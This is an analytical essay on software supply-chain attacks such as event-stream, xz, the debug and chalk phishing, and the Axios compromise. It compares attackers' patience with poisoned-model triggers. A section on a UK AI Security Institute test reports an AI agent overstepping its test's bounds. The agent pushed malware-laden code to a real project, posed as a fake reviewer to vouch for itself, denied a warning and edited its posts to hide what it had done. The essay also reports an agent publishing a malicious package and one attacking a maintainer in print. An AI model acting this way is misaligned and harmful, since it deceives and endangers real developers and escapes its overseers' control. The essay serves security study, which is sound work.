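The package description resembles the trigger of a poisoned model. The attacker picked a context that the victim would supply during ordinary work, and flatmap-stream would have behaved normally for anyone who tested it in another project. But decryption requires an exact match. If Copay's developers had changed one letter of their description, the payload would have stayed encrypted, whereas a model can respond to a context that is only similar to its trigger.

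Once investigators suspected flatmap-stream, they also had an encrypted text and a limited number of possible keys. A GitHub user called maths22 tried the descriptions of npm packages one after another until one produced readable code. Someone who suspects that a model has been poisoned has no such file to decrypt, and if they guess the trigger wrong, the model gives the same normal answer as a clean one.

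### A warning that nobody could explain

On 29 October the developer Jayden Seric noticed a warning from nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its code changes. As he recounts in a GitHub post (2018), the warning was about an outdated encryption function called createDecipher, and it appeared when nodemon ran under version 11 of Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The warning was odd because nodemon had no obvious reason to decrypt anything.

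In the GitHub discussion he opened, *Deprecation warning at start*, other users confirmed the warning, and one posted a trace showing that it came from flatmap-stream's minified file. The first stage tested whether it was in Copay by attempting a decryption, so it called the outdated function in other projects too. The attacker could have avoided the warning by using the function's newer version. In the interview, Tarr wondered whether the encryption was overkill, since unencrypted malicious code might have attracted less attention.

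Three weeks passed before anyone understood the warning. On 20 November Ayrton Sparling, who posts as FallingSnow, compared the minified file with the readable source and found code that was in only one of them. He spent much of a day trying to decrypt it and failed, then posted on event-stream's GitHub page to report an injection attack, though he still did not know what the code did. Grander and Tal think the code would otherwise probably have gone unnoticed for a long time.

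Tarr could not withdraw the release because he no longer had access to event-stream. A couple of weeks after the handover, he had given up about 340 old modules for the sake of his mental health. He transferred many of them to an account whose password he deliberately forgot. Where a module already had another active maintainer, he only removed himself, and he did this with event-stream, which seemed to be in good hands. He believes that if he had kept his access, he would have unpublished the bad version as soon as Sparling reported it, and the story would probably never have made the news.

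According to npm's report, its security team learned of the problem on the morning of 26 November. That day, npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 and took ownership of event-stream. Seric disputes the date. He says he filed a report the day after Sparling's discovery, got an error page, and then alerted npm on Twitter. An npm executive later told him nobody had been watching Twitter over the Thanksgiving weekend. Wayne also concludes that people had told npm by 22 November at the latest, so the malicious release stayed available for at least four days after the first warning.

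### Millions of downloads, and how many victims?

Snyk, the security company where Grander and Tal worked, counted nearly 8 million downloads of flatmap-stream. CNCF TAG Security estimates over 12 million downloads containing the vulnerability, apparently by multiplying 1.5 million weekly downloads by eight.

Neither figure is a good measure of harm. Snyk's count starts in September and so includes almost four weeks in which the package was harmless. Sparling noticed that the newest version of flatmap-stream no longer contained the injection, so some of the later downloads may also have been clean. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because companies often have servers that reinstall every dependency each time they test a program, and a single project can account for hundreds of downloads. On nearly all the machines that installed the package, the payload could not decrypt itself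 and so did nothing.

Nobody has published the relevant figure, the number of people with large balances who opened an affected version of Copay. Copay first said that no build containing the malicious code had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained it. Wayne writes that Copay accidentally updated its dependencies on 25 September and released the result on 1 October, but the payload did not exist until 5 October. Either his dates are slightly wrong or Copay picked up the malicious version in a later build.

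BitPay told customers not to open the affected versions and to move their money to new wallets. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack succeeded and directly affected several users, but they describe no individual theft. Tarr said in the interview that the attack failed completely and that, as he understood it, the wallet had not been fully released. The second claim is hard to reconcile with BitPay's warning. It was unclear whether anyone had lost money when The Next Web's *PSA* (2018) reported the story on 27 November, and these later accounts don't resolve the question.

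### Was it Tarr's fault?

Many people in the GitHub thread blamed Tarr. One commenter told him that publishing something, even for free, made him responsible for it. Another saw a huge difference between no longer maintaining a package and handing it to a hacker, which takes more effort than doing nothing. Tarr could have marked the project as abandoned and left the last good version in place. In his short explanation in the thread, he didn't mention trying to find out who was asking to maintain it.

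Tarr refused to apologise. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), posted as dominictarr on the day npm removed the packages, he wrote that he had shared publishing rights before and that this had been common practice since npm's early days. Snyk agrees that such transfers are fairly common. Tarr had written event-stream for fun, while learning. He argued that the author of a popular package has all of the responsibility and gets "literally nothing" in return. He wanted users to pay maintainers or, preferably, help maintain the packages they depend on.

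Wayne takes this further, using the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's method of accident analysis, which looks for faults in the whole system rather than for one guilty person. Copay had about 2,700 dependencies, managed by very roughly 1,700 people. Asking each of them to be more careful would not have made Copay safe, because an attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake. Copay's developers could not realistically audit so much code, and npm did not tell anyone that event-stream had a new maintainer. The maintainers of every package in the chain between Copay and flatmap-stream could reasonably have assumed that somebody else was checking.

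A more cautious Tarr would probably have stopped this attempt, as his critics say. Giving a stranger the right to publish to millions of machines was a bad decision, though a normal one at the time. But it is less clear what he should have checked. A rule that newcomers must contribute for a while first would have delayed right9ctrl, and Jia Tan later satisfied a much stricter version of it. Abandoning the package might not have been safe either. Tarr pointed out that an attacker could then have published a "maintained" copy and invited event-stream's users to switch.

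## Are attackers usually this patient?

Most attackers whose attacks have been discovered were much less patient than Jia Tan. The table compares xz Utils and event-stream with six other cases, some of them single attacks and some whole campaigns. Only xz Utils has a documented preparation time of more than a year.

| Case | Preparation time | Dormancy | Route of entry | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
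| xz Utils (2021–2024) | 848 days | Exposed before any known use | Became a maintainer | Secret access to servers |
| event-stream (2018) | 31–61 days | Unknown | Became a maintainer | Stealing cryptocurrency |
| Essential Plugin, add-ons for WordPress (2025–2026) | Several months | 240 days | Bought the business | Money from search spam |
| Magento shop extensions (2019–2025) | Unknown | Up to about 6 years | Broke into vendors' servers | Unknown |
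| MALFEX (since 2023) | Not applicable | None known | Published new packages | Stealing passwords and cryptocurrency |
| debug and chalk (September 2025) | Probably under a day | None known | Tricked a maintainer out of his login | Stealing cryptocurrency |
| Shai-Hulud (since September 2025) | Unknown for the first package, then automatic | None known | Stolen logins | Stealing more logins |
| PolinRider (since late 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Compromised GitHub accounts | Stealing secrets and cryptocurrency |

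MALFEX has no preparation time because the attacker published packages of their own and had no maintainer to win over.

### Attacks that took minutes

Debug and chalk are small JavaScript packages that print diagnostic messages and coloured text. Josh Junon maintained these and other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to the security company Aikido, quoted in LWN's *npm debug and chalk packages compromised (Aikido)*. On 8 September 2025 Junon fell for a phishing email that asked him to reset his npm two-factor authentication. In an apology reproduced in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, he wrote that the email "looked very legitimate" and that he'd had a stressful week.

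The attackers registered a web address resembling npm's on 5 September, according to breached.company, or on 4 September, according to Strobes. Breached.company reports that they sent the email at 13:00 UTC, and *npm Supply Chain Attack* (Harel, 2025) puts the first malicious release at 13:16. If both times are right, the release came 16 minutes after the email.

The new versions redirected cryptocurrency payments made in web browsers. Aikido warned the public an hour after the first release, but the packages were so popular that the attack had affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to a Wiz Research figure repeated in AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*.

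AWS attributes the attack, with medium confidence, to a North Korean group that wants money. It also links the group to a malicious file in typo-crypto, a little-used package, in March 2025, and thinks the file was a test. The attackers may therefore have practised for six months before they wrote to Junon. Preparation time measures only how long they spent on his packages, so it understates the effort they put into the attack.

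Stealing maintainers' credentials was already common. In July 2025, another phishing campaign stole the tokens maintainers use to publish on npm. The Hacker News' *Malware Injected in npm Packages* (2025) reports that the attackers then released malicious versions of several popular packages without changing the packages' GitHub repositories.

The Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads by itself, automated this kind of theft. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches their machine for login details and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages the developer maintains, which can then infect anyone who installs them. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the first outbreak to the package @ctrl/tinycolor. By 23 September 2025, researchers had found more than 180 compromised packages.

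Later attacks were faster. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. The attackers did not have to befriend the maintainers. They needed only the credentials of maintainers whom users already trusted.

### Commits that look older than they are

PolinRider, another campaign linked to North Korea, makes patience harder to measure. The attackers gain access to a developer's GitHub account and add hidden JavaScript to repositories the developer already owns. Researchers had found 675 such repositories by 8 March 2026 and 1,951, belonging to 1,047 owners, by 12 April, according to OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI*.

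A script then hides the change by replacing the latest commit with a version that contains the malicious code but keeps the original date, and overwriting the history on GitHub. On 23 June 2026 the attackers altered several of one developer's repositories almost simultaneously. A visitor to the commit log would have seen nothing new that day, because the attackers had reused a commit from 3 May.

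Npm and PyPI offered some protection because a maintainer has to upload each release separately. Go's package system fetches code straight from the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can also publish. A later post by OpenSourceMalware lists a compromised Go package with a version label dated September 2022, but *PolinRider*, the security company Socket's page on the campaign, dates the first discovery to 7 December 2025. Go takes the date in such labels from the commit, so the label probably shows 2022 only because the attackers kept the old commit date.

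Someone who relied on these dates could conclude that the attackers planted code in 2022 and waited three years. The xz timeline is more reliable because much of it comes from messages on a public mailing list, which Jia Tan could not rewrite. PolinRider seems to have been quick and fairly indiscriminate. OpenSourceMalware found that 93.5% of victims were individual developers and that the malware spread automatically among low-profile packages. An analyst quoted in SC Media's *North Korean PolinRider supply chain attack targets 108 unique repos* thinks the aim was to steal developers' secrets and cryptocurrency.

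### A long campaign can consist of short attacks

The MALFEX campaign has been running for more than three years. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), which relays research by two security companies, describes what appears to be a lone attacker who has published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The malicious packages infect Windows computers with programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency or give the attacker remote control.

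None of this required a three-year wait. The attacker published a package, infected some of the people who installed it, and published another. Each package could bring in money immediately, and losing one did not ruin the others. The attacker wasn't especially careful either, since one package's description credits the "Malfex team" and names its owner. That package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads up to 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *MALFEX*. It was still on npm when the researchers last checked.

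Checkmarx, one of the two companies, describes a similar routine by a group called LofyGang. The group published a clean package that depended on a malicious one. Whenever npm removed the malicious package, the group supplied a replacement and updated the clean package to use it.

Campaigns like these are evidence of persistence. Jia Tan's operation was riskier, because failure on the last day would have wasted more than two years of work.

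### Six years in Magento shops

Magento is an open-source platform for online shops, and independent vendors sell extensions for it. On 1 May 2025 the security company Sansec reported the same backdoor in 21 extensions that three vendors had published between 2019 and 2022. Sansec's *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025) estimates that 500 to 1,000 shops were running these extensions. The backdoor was a fake licence check that let an outsider upload a file and run it on the shop's server. Attackers had been using it since at least 20 April 2025.

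Sansec concluded that the attackers had broken into the vendors' download servers, and two of the vendors confirmed parts of this account to The Stack. Meetanshi said someone had hacked its server in 2019 and altered some products, and that it had replaced them within 6 to 12 months. Tigren, which had at first denied any hack, found the backdoor in an old version of one extension.

The backdoor was real, and the oldest copies had circulated for about six years, but it is less certain that anyone planned to wait that long. Andrew Henwood, the founder of a security company, told The Stack that this was either a very long-term plan or a backdoor that people had forgotten and recently rediscovered. The 2019 versions required no password or key, so anyone who read the code of the fake licence check could have used them. Later versions required a secret key. If the 2025 attackers used those, they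 had probably either planted the backdoor themselves or obtained the key from the people who did. Sansec didn't report which versions the attackers used.

Earlier use could also have gone unnoticed, so the table gives six years as an upper limit. For the newest extensions, which date from 2022, the limit is closer to three years.

### Buying trust

The WordPress case shows more clearly that someone was willing to wait. A team in India had spent years building Essential Plugin, a collection of more than 30 add-ons for WordPress, the software behind many websites. In early 2025 a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for the business, according to anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that the add-ons had 400,000 installations in total.

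The new owner planted the backdoor in their first change to the code, on 8 August 2025. The public description of the release listed only a compatibility check. Nothing further happened until 5 April 2026, 240 days later, when the attackers began sending malicious code to the affected sites. The code showed spam links and fake pages only to Google's crawler, the program that reads websites for the search engine. WordPress.org closed all the add-ons on 7 April.

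It isn't clear why the buyer waited. The delay gave more sites time to install the new version, and it may have made any connection to the sale less obvious. The buyer did not have to spend a year answering bug reports to gain control. The price could be modest, too. According to anchor.host, another buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for a WordPress add-on with 200,000 installations and filled it with advertisements for payday loans.

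Shorter delays are fairly common, and they cost attackers little:

- In a North Korean campaign built around fake job offers, the package bigmathutils attracted over 10,000 downloads before its first malicious version appeared, according to The Hacker News' *Lazarus Campaign Plants Malicious Packages in npm and PyPI Ecosystems* (2026). The attackers behind event-stream had used the same trick with flatmap-stream.
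- The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a Shai-Hulud imitation that waits 48 to 96 hours before it starts to spread, which would outlast a short automated test.
- Microsoft (2026) found 33 npm packages that only collected information about the machines they ran on. The attackers could switch them to full exploitation later, from their own server.

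### Is there a second xz?

None of the other cases in the table involved a stranger who worked inside a project for years before attacking it. The xz attack is still the best-documented evidence of that kind of patience.

Writing two years after the xz attack, AWS sees the attacks on debug, chalk and axios as its successors, because in each case the attackers exploited a maintainer's good reputation. The comparison seems loose to me, because Jia Tan spent more than a year building a reputation, while the attackers of debug and chalk used an email to steal one.

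AWS also reports that some attackers now publish useful packages and behave like real maintainers for "weeks or months" before they attack. It names no examples, so outsiders can't check how common this is. Even if it is common, working on one's own package for several months takes much less commitment than working on somebody else's for 848 days.

### The cost of waiting

An attacker who waits longer can gain more trust and more users, but must do more work and leaves more time for an unrelated event to spoil the plan, as a proposed change to libsystemd nearly did for the xz attack.

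Suppose that in any year there is a 30% chance that some unrelated change ruins the attack. The number is invented, but it makes the trade-off easier to see. The probability that the plan survives a wait of $t$ days is then

$$P(t) = (1-0.3)^{t/365}$$

Jia Tan's first patch and the hidden files were 847 days apart. Over that time the plan would survive with probability $0.7^{847/365}$, or about 44%. The result depends heavily on the assumed risk:

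| Wait | 10% yearly risk | 30% yearly risk | 50% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 days (event-stream, at most) | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 240 days (Essential Plugin's dormancy) | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| 847 days (xz) | 78% | 44% | 20% |
| 6 years (Magento, at most) | 53% | 12% | 2% |

At a 30% yearly risk, an attack after 847 days must be worth about 2.3 times as much as an immediate one to break even, before counting the labour. An attacker who could already strike should wait another year only if the attack's value will grow by more than 43% in that time, since $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.

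The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every change ends the attack. An attacker who hasn't yet settled on a technical route can choose another one. An attacker can also hurry, as Jia Tan may have done.

A rich organisation could spread the risk further by infiltrating several projects at once. If three independent attempts each had a 44% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 82%. Each attempt would need its own false identity and years of plausible work, so this strategy suits an organisation with staff. Nobody has shown that Jia Tan's operators worked this way.

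Most thieves would probably gain little from being patient. A single email to Junon gave the attackers access to packages with billions of weekly downloads, and they could hardly have reached many more people by waiting two years. But stolen access tends not to last, because the real maintainer is still there. Junon began trying to regain control once someone had warned him. In the xz case, the person who would normally have investigated strange errors was the attacker, who could explain them away. A stolen login is therefore enough for an attacker who wants to redirect payments for an afternoon, but one who wants to enter servers unnoticed for years has a reason to become a maintainer.

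### Rare, or rarely seen?

The table could mean that patience really is rare because theft takes fewer resources. The North Korean groups support this explanation. They have state backing and could probably sustain a long infiltration, but their known attacks mostly rely on phishing, stolen accounts and fake packages. Quick attacks can also pay well. A fake package called indexed-btree appeared on npm on 18 June 2026 and was gone by 22 September. Its operators may have made 109 ether (a cryptocurrency), then worth about €231,000, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026).

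The other explanation is that patient attacks only look rare because the successful ones go undetected. If the xz backdoor had been better written, Freund might never have noticed it, and xz would not be in the table. The Magento backdoor also went unnoticed in working software for years. However, this explanation would fit almost any table, even if xz had been the only attempt. The possibility of undetected attacks makes the lack of further cases less reassuring, but it gives no basis for estimating how many there are.

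I think the two explanations apply to different attackers, and the motives in the table are the best guide to which is which. 

Thieves eventually have to take the money, which tends to expose them. The buyer of Essential Plugin stayed hidden for eight months but lost the add-ons within two days of using the backdoor. If thieves often spent years on infiltration, more of these operations should have surfaced by now, so patience is probably rare among them. Spies can use a backdoor sparingly, or keep it for an emergency, and may never be exposed. The only publicly known case is xz, if spies were behind it, and we can infer very little from it about how many others have tried.

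A long campaign to poison a code model would probably appeal more to this second kind of attacker than to a thief, who can make money sooner by stealing a login. The many quick thefts therefore don't make such a campaign much less likely, though xz is still only weak evidence for one.

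## How are maintainers persuaded, and can AI do the persuading?

An attacker who wants to change someone else's project has to get past its maintainer. Known attackers have earned a role through useful work, made it look as if users wanted a new maintainer, or tricked the maintainer into handing over login details.

| Method | What it exploits | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Maintainers need help and tend to trust people who provide it | A long public record that looks like an honest volunteer's |
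| Apparent public demand | Tiredness and a sense of duty | Messages from accounts with little history |
| Deception to get credentials | Everyday habits such as logging in and installing updates | Little in public beforehand, then malware, private messages and odd releases |

Attackers can combine these methods. Jia Tan was already sending good patches to xz when Kumar and Ens began pressing Lasse Collin for a new maintainer. Dominic Tarr needed very little persuading, since he gave event-stream to a stranger who offered to maintain it.

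Useful work leaves the most evidence, but before the attack that evidence makes the attacker look trustworthy. Jia Tan won the project's trust with legitimate updates (Computer Weekly, 2024), and a sincere volunteer would have left much the same record. False public demand is easier to spot because several accounts have to post in public, where others can compare their names, addresses and timing. But real users complain too, and some open an account just to do so.

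According to Krebs on Security (2025), the fake npm site used to phish the maintainer of debug and chalk also asked for his one-time login code, so that extra security step did not protect him. Deceiving a maintainer leaves almost no public trace until the malicious release. After the release, investigators have malware and server addresses to study, which is partly why they know more about who attacked the JavaScript library Axios in 2026 than about Jia Tan.

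### The warning of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, 17 days after Freund disclosed the xz backdoor, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced that someone might have tried to take over another project. OpenJS hosts 35 JavaScript projects, including Node.js and jQuery, and OpenSSF works on the security of open-source software. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, the foundations' heads, Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), described a series of suspicious emails to an OpenJS council.

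The emails carried different names, but their messages were similar and their GitHub-linked email addresses overlapped. Whoever sent them urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, without naming any, and wanted to become a maintainer of the project despite having done little work on it. OpenJS gave none of them privileged access. Its team noticed a similar pattern in two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported its concerns to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

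The emails resemble the pressure on Collin, but the people who wrote to OpenJS asked for a role almost at once, whereas Jia Tan contributed to xz for 14 months before the earliest proof of commit access. The foundations did not name the projects, publish the emails or say when they arrived. Whoever sent them may have started before the xz attack became known, or may have copied it after reading the news. Somebody who just wanted "maintainer" on a CV could also have written such emails, although the overlapping addresses make an innocent explanation less likely.

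Fortune (2024) reported the warning as saying that xz "probably wasn't a one-off". The statement's subtitle has "likely not an isolated incident", but its first sentence has the weaker "may not be", which fits the published evidence better.

The statement also lists warning signs for maintainers, among them:

- friendly but aggressive and persistent attention from people the community barely knows
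- a newcomer who asks to become a maintainer
- endorsements from other unknown accounts
- urgency that pushes the maintainer to review less carefully or skip a control

It also asks maintainers to notice when a conversation leaves them doubting themselves or feeling that they don't do enough for the project, because someone may be manipulating them. This is sensible advice, but an overworked volunteer may feel that way even when no one is. Ginn and Arasaratnam admit that their technical recommendations, such as stronger logins and a second reviewer, won't stop a persistent manipulator, and they consider well-supported maintainers the main deterrent. OpenJS had an advantage over Collin because the emails went to a council whose members could discuss them, while he had to judge the messages about xz largely by himself.

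### How a fake company got into Axios

The people who compromised Axios two years later avoided most of these warning signs. Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to request data over the web, and it is downloaded around 100 million times a week. The attackers didn't ask for a role in the project or complain about how Jason Saayman, its lead maintainer, ran it.

*Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's account. About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a company contacted him. The attackers had copied the company and the founder's "likeness", which could mean anything from a borrowed photograph to an AI-generated face. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Its channels shared what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts, and it had profiles, which Saayman now presumes were fake,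 for the company's staff and for other open-source maintainers.

Next they scheduled a Microsoft Teams video call that several people appeared to attend. The Hacker News (2026) describes the call as fake. Saayman saw a message saying that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. The attackers used it to get his npm account credentials.

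Assured (2026), citing Socket, says the attackers scheduled the call with a "disarming lack of urgency", which is unusual in this kind of fraud. A maintainer who had learned to distrust strangers in a hurry would have had less reason to be suspicious.

The release itself went quickly. In Saayman's timeline, with all times in UTC:

- 30 March, 05:57: A new package called plain-crypto-js appears on npm.
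- 31 March, 00:21: The attackers publish Axios 1.14.1, which depends on a malicious version of plain-crypto-js.
- About 01:00: They publish 0.30.4, with the same payload, for people who use an older series of Axios. Outsiders detect the attack and post warnings on the project's page, and the attackers delete the warnings from the stolen account.
- 01:38: Another Axios developer proposes marking the versions as unsafe to use, tells the community about the deleted warnings and contacts npm.
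- 03:15: The malicious versions are gone from npm.

Version 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. The attack took about two weeks to prepare, compared with 848 days for xz and perhaps 16 minutes for debug and chalk.

SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target High-Profile Node.js Maintainers* estimates that over 3 million users probably installed the malicious versions. That seems too high. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, give typical weekly downloads of 100 million for one affected version and 83 million for the other. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, there were about 2.8 million during the attack, and as with event-stream, downloads overstate the number of users.

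The theft also left evidence in the release process. Legitimate releases in Axios's main series all came through an automated process on GitHub (TrendAI, 2026), but the attackers published with Saayman's stolen npm credentials and had changed the email address on his account to their own. Someone who checked where the new release came from could have noticed something was wrong, but programmers who just ran an update had no reason to check.

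Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018. The malware that infected Axios users was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and the server that controlled it received connections from a private network node the group had used previously. Attackers can share or imitate tools, so this isn't proof, but it is much better evidence than the time zones in Jia Tan's commits. Datadog Security Labs (2026) separately judged the attack unrelated to a campaign by another group, TeamPCP, which had compromised several open-source projects earlier that month.

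### The maintainers who said no

Saayman was one of many targets. After the attack, other maintainers told Socket that strangers had approached them in a similar way. They included John-David Dalton, who created the utility library Lodash; Matteo Collina, who leads the web framework Fastify; Scott Motte, who created dotenv; and Jordan Harband, who maintains many small compatibility packages. The Hacker News describes two of the approaches in more detail.

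Pelle Wessman, a maintainer of the testing tool mocha, received an invitation to record a podcast. The link led to a fake version of a real recording site. The fake site displayed a believable error message and offered an app to fix the problem. When Wessman refused to run the app, the attackers asked him to type a command instead. He refused again, and they erased the conversations and disappeared.

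A supposed representative of a company called Openfort contacted Jean Burellier, a Node.js contributor, on LinkedIn. After friendly conversation, he joined two Slack workspaces, where the attackers put him in a private channel with no other visible members. During a fake Teams call, he later declined to install an update and suggested rescheduling. The attackers removed him from the workspaces and deleted the messages.

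These stories show that refusing works, but not how often the method succeeds. People who refused have a good story to tell, while those who installed the program may be too embarrassed to tell theirs or may not know that anything happened.

The campaign also shows how a few weeks of friendliness can be an efficient use of attackers' time, because they can reuse the same convincing company and call script on one maintainer after another. Taylor Monahan, a researcher quoted by The Hacker News, says this group previously targeted investors, public figures and founders of cryptocurrency companies. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports a later OpenSSF warning that unknown attackers were approaching other open-source developers in a similar way.

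### An AI agent with two accounts

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code, though no one had told it to. An agent is a language model that can act by itself, for example by running commands and browsing the web. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was studying how well agents could break into a simulated computer network and find protected data.

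AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the web for terms from the simulated network and found coincidental matches, which led it to two real developers and their public project. It wrongly concluded that compromising this project would get it into the simulated network. The agent then proposed a genuine-looking bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, researched the maintainers and created accounts under false names.

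Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, posted a public warning that the proposal contained malware. He had found the proposal on the page of myNetwork, a program that scans networks, while looking for projects to improve his CV (Reuters, 2026). The agent denied this through the account that had submitted the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one reply: "I don't think your warning is fair".

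The agent then used a second account, "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, to say that she had reviewed the code and found it clean. According to a diagram summarising the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that it would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its verification.

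Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to check his suspicions, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and used other false names to send files to people connected with the project. AISI could not determine whether the recipients opened the files, and found no resulting harm.

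The agent put malicious code into its first contribution and had less than a day and a half to get it accepted. Collin would probably have rejected Jia Tan's first patch too if it had contained the backdoor. The agent's failure is therefore evidence that hasty persuasion by an AI agent doesn't work, but we can infer much less from it about a patient agent.

It isn't clear how often an agent would do this elsewhere. AISI stresses that it saw few such events, and under unusual conditions. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and an error in the instructions ruled out the intended way into the simulated network, so the agent had reason to look for another. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

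*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes two analyses from 23 October 2026. Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. Because the replays started partway through the run, the 83% overstates how often the model would attack a real project if it started the task from the beginning.

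AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told repeatedly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated, but when asked, it often acknowledged that it might do harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Demir faced the same false witness whether or not the agent took him for part of a simulation.

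The agent's arguments unsettled someone who had already found the malware, but they failed because Demir could test the code. AISI says that a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. A second or third friendly reviewer could not have changed the result of that test. The institute also warns that several cases were close calls that depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

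AI agents can also pressure maintainers in cruder ways. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who reviews code for the plotting library matplotlib, closed a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article accusing him of discrimination and insecurity, according to AI Digests' *A Bot Published a Hit Piece on the Developer Who Rejected Its* (2026).

### Does AI remove the cost of patience?

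For more than two years, Jia Tan's operators had to write roughly four patches a week, answer emails and perhaps run several sockpuppets. A capable agent could now do much of this at little cost. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on supply-chain security, told Reuters that such agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of attempts to trick maintainers. Gooding worries about projects whose maintainers have little time for review, since an agent can fabricate the contribution history and community feedback that maintainers use to judge a stranger.

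A false identity can also outlast the agent that created it. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in other runs found and used them. A campaign lasting years would need something like this, because no single run lasts that long, but everything in this example happened within four days.

Cheap labour doesn't make the calendar move faster, though. An attacker who wants two years of conversation with a maintainer still has to wait two years, during which the project may change or somebody may become suspicious. What cheap labour buys is more attempts. Suppose that an agent cuts the cost of an infiltration by 90%. The money for one attempt then pays for ten, and if each has the 44% chance of surviving 847 days from the earlier example, about four would survive on average:

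$$10 \times 0.44 = 4.4$$

This assumes that the attempts fail independently, which is doubtful because one discovery could expose the others. Overlapping addresses linked the supposed strangers who emailed OpenJS, and similar habits might link agents built on one model. After finding one, investigators would look for other accounts that behaved the same way. But even if several attempts failed, a small group could perhaps carry out a campaign that once seemed to require a large organisation. The effort behind xz is therefore now a weaker reason to expect such patience only from governments.

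Maintainers will probably adapt. If anyone can produce hundreds of useful patches, maintainers can infer less about a contributor from a record of them. Matplotlib already requires contributors to be human and able to show that they understand their own code. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest that projects ask whether anyone has seen a contributor in working-group meetings or met them at an event. Video calls are weaker evidence since the Axios compromise, but an attacker still has to send a person to a conference to meet maintainers there.

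Some attacks don't require persuasion. Gooding reports that in a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and that it ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The agent needed no maintainer's approval because the package was new. But few people have a reason to install a new package, and the stolen credentials came from a security company's automated scanner.

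An attacker who wants to reach the users of an established project still needs trust that somebody has built up over time. An AI agent can't build that trust in a day. It can backdate commits, as the PolinRider attackers did, but it can't go back and get two years of replies from a real maintainer.

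## How long do compromises stay hidden, and how are they found?

The xz backdoor became public 34 days after its release, and the event-stream payload after 46. Both times are shorter than the median in an early study of malicious packages.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) between November 2015 and November 2019. Release dates came from a service that monitors registries, and dates of exposure came from advisories and incident reports. The median time to discovery was 67 days, and the mean was 209 days because some packages went undetected for years. The longest case was the takeover of an abandoned npm package called rpc-websocket, which lasted 1,216 days. The shortest was minus one day, for a package whose developers had bundled in a component already publicly known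 to be infected.

Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives because the registries had deleted the originals. A package removed within hours was less likely to be archived, so the sample probably overrepresents long-lived ones. Of the 174, 157 belonged to 21 groups with shared code or dependencies, which leaves about 38 separate attacks. And 61% had names that imitated those of real packages, to catch people who mistyped. The 67-day figure therefore mostly reflects mass-produced packages with few users.

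### Takeovers found within hours

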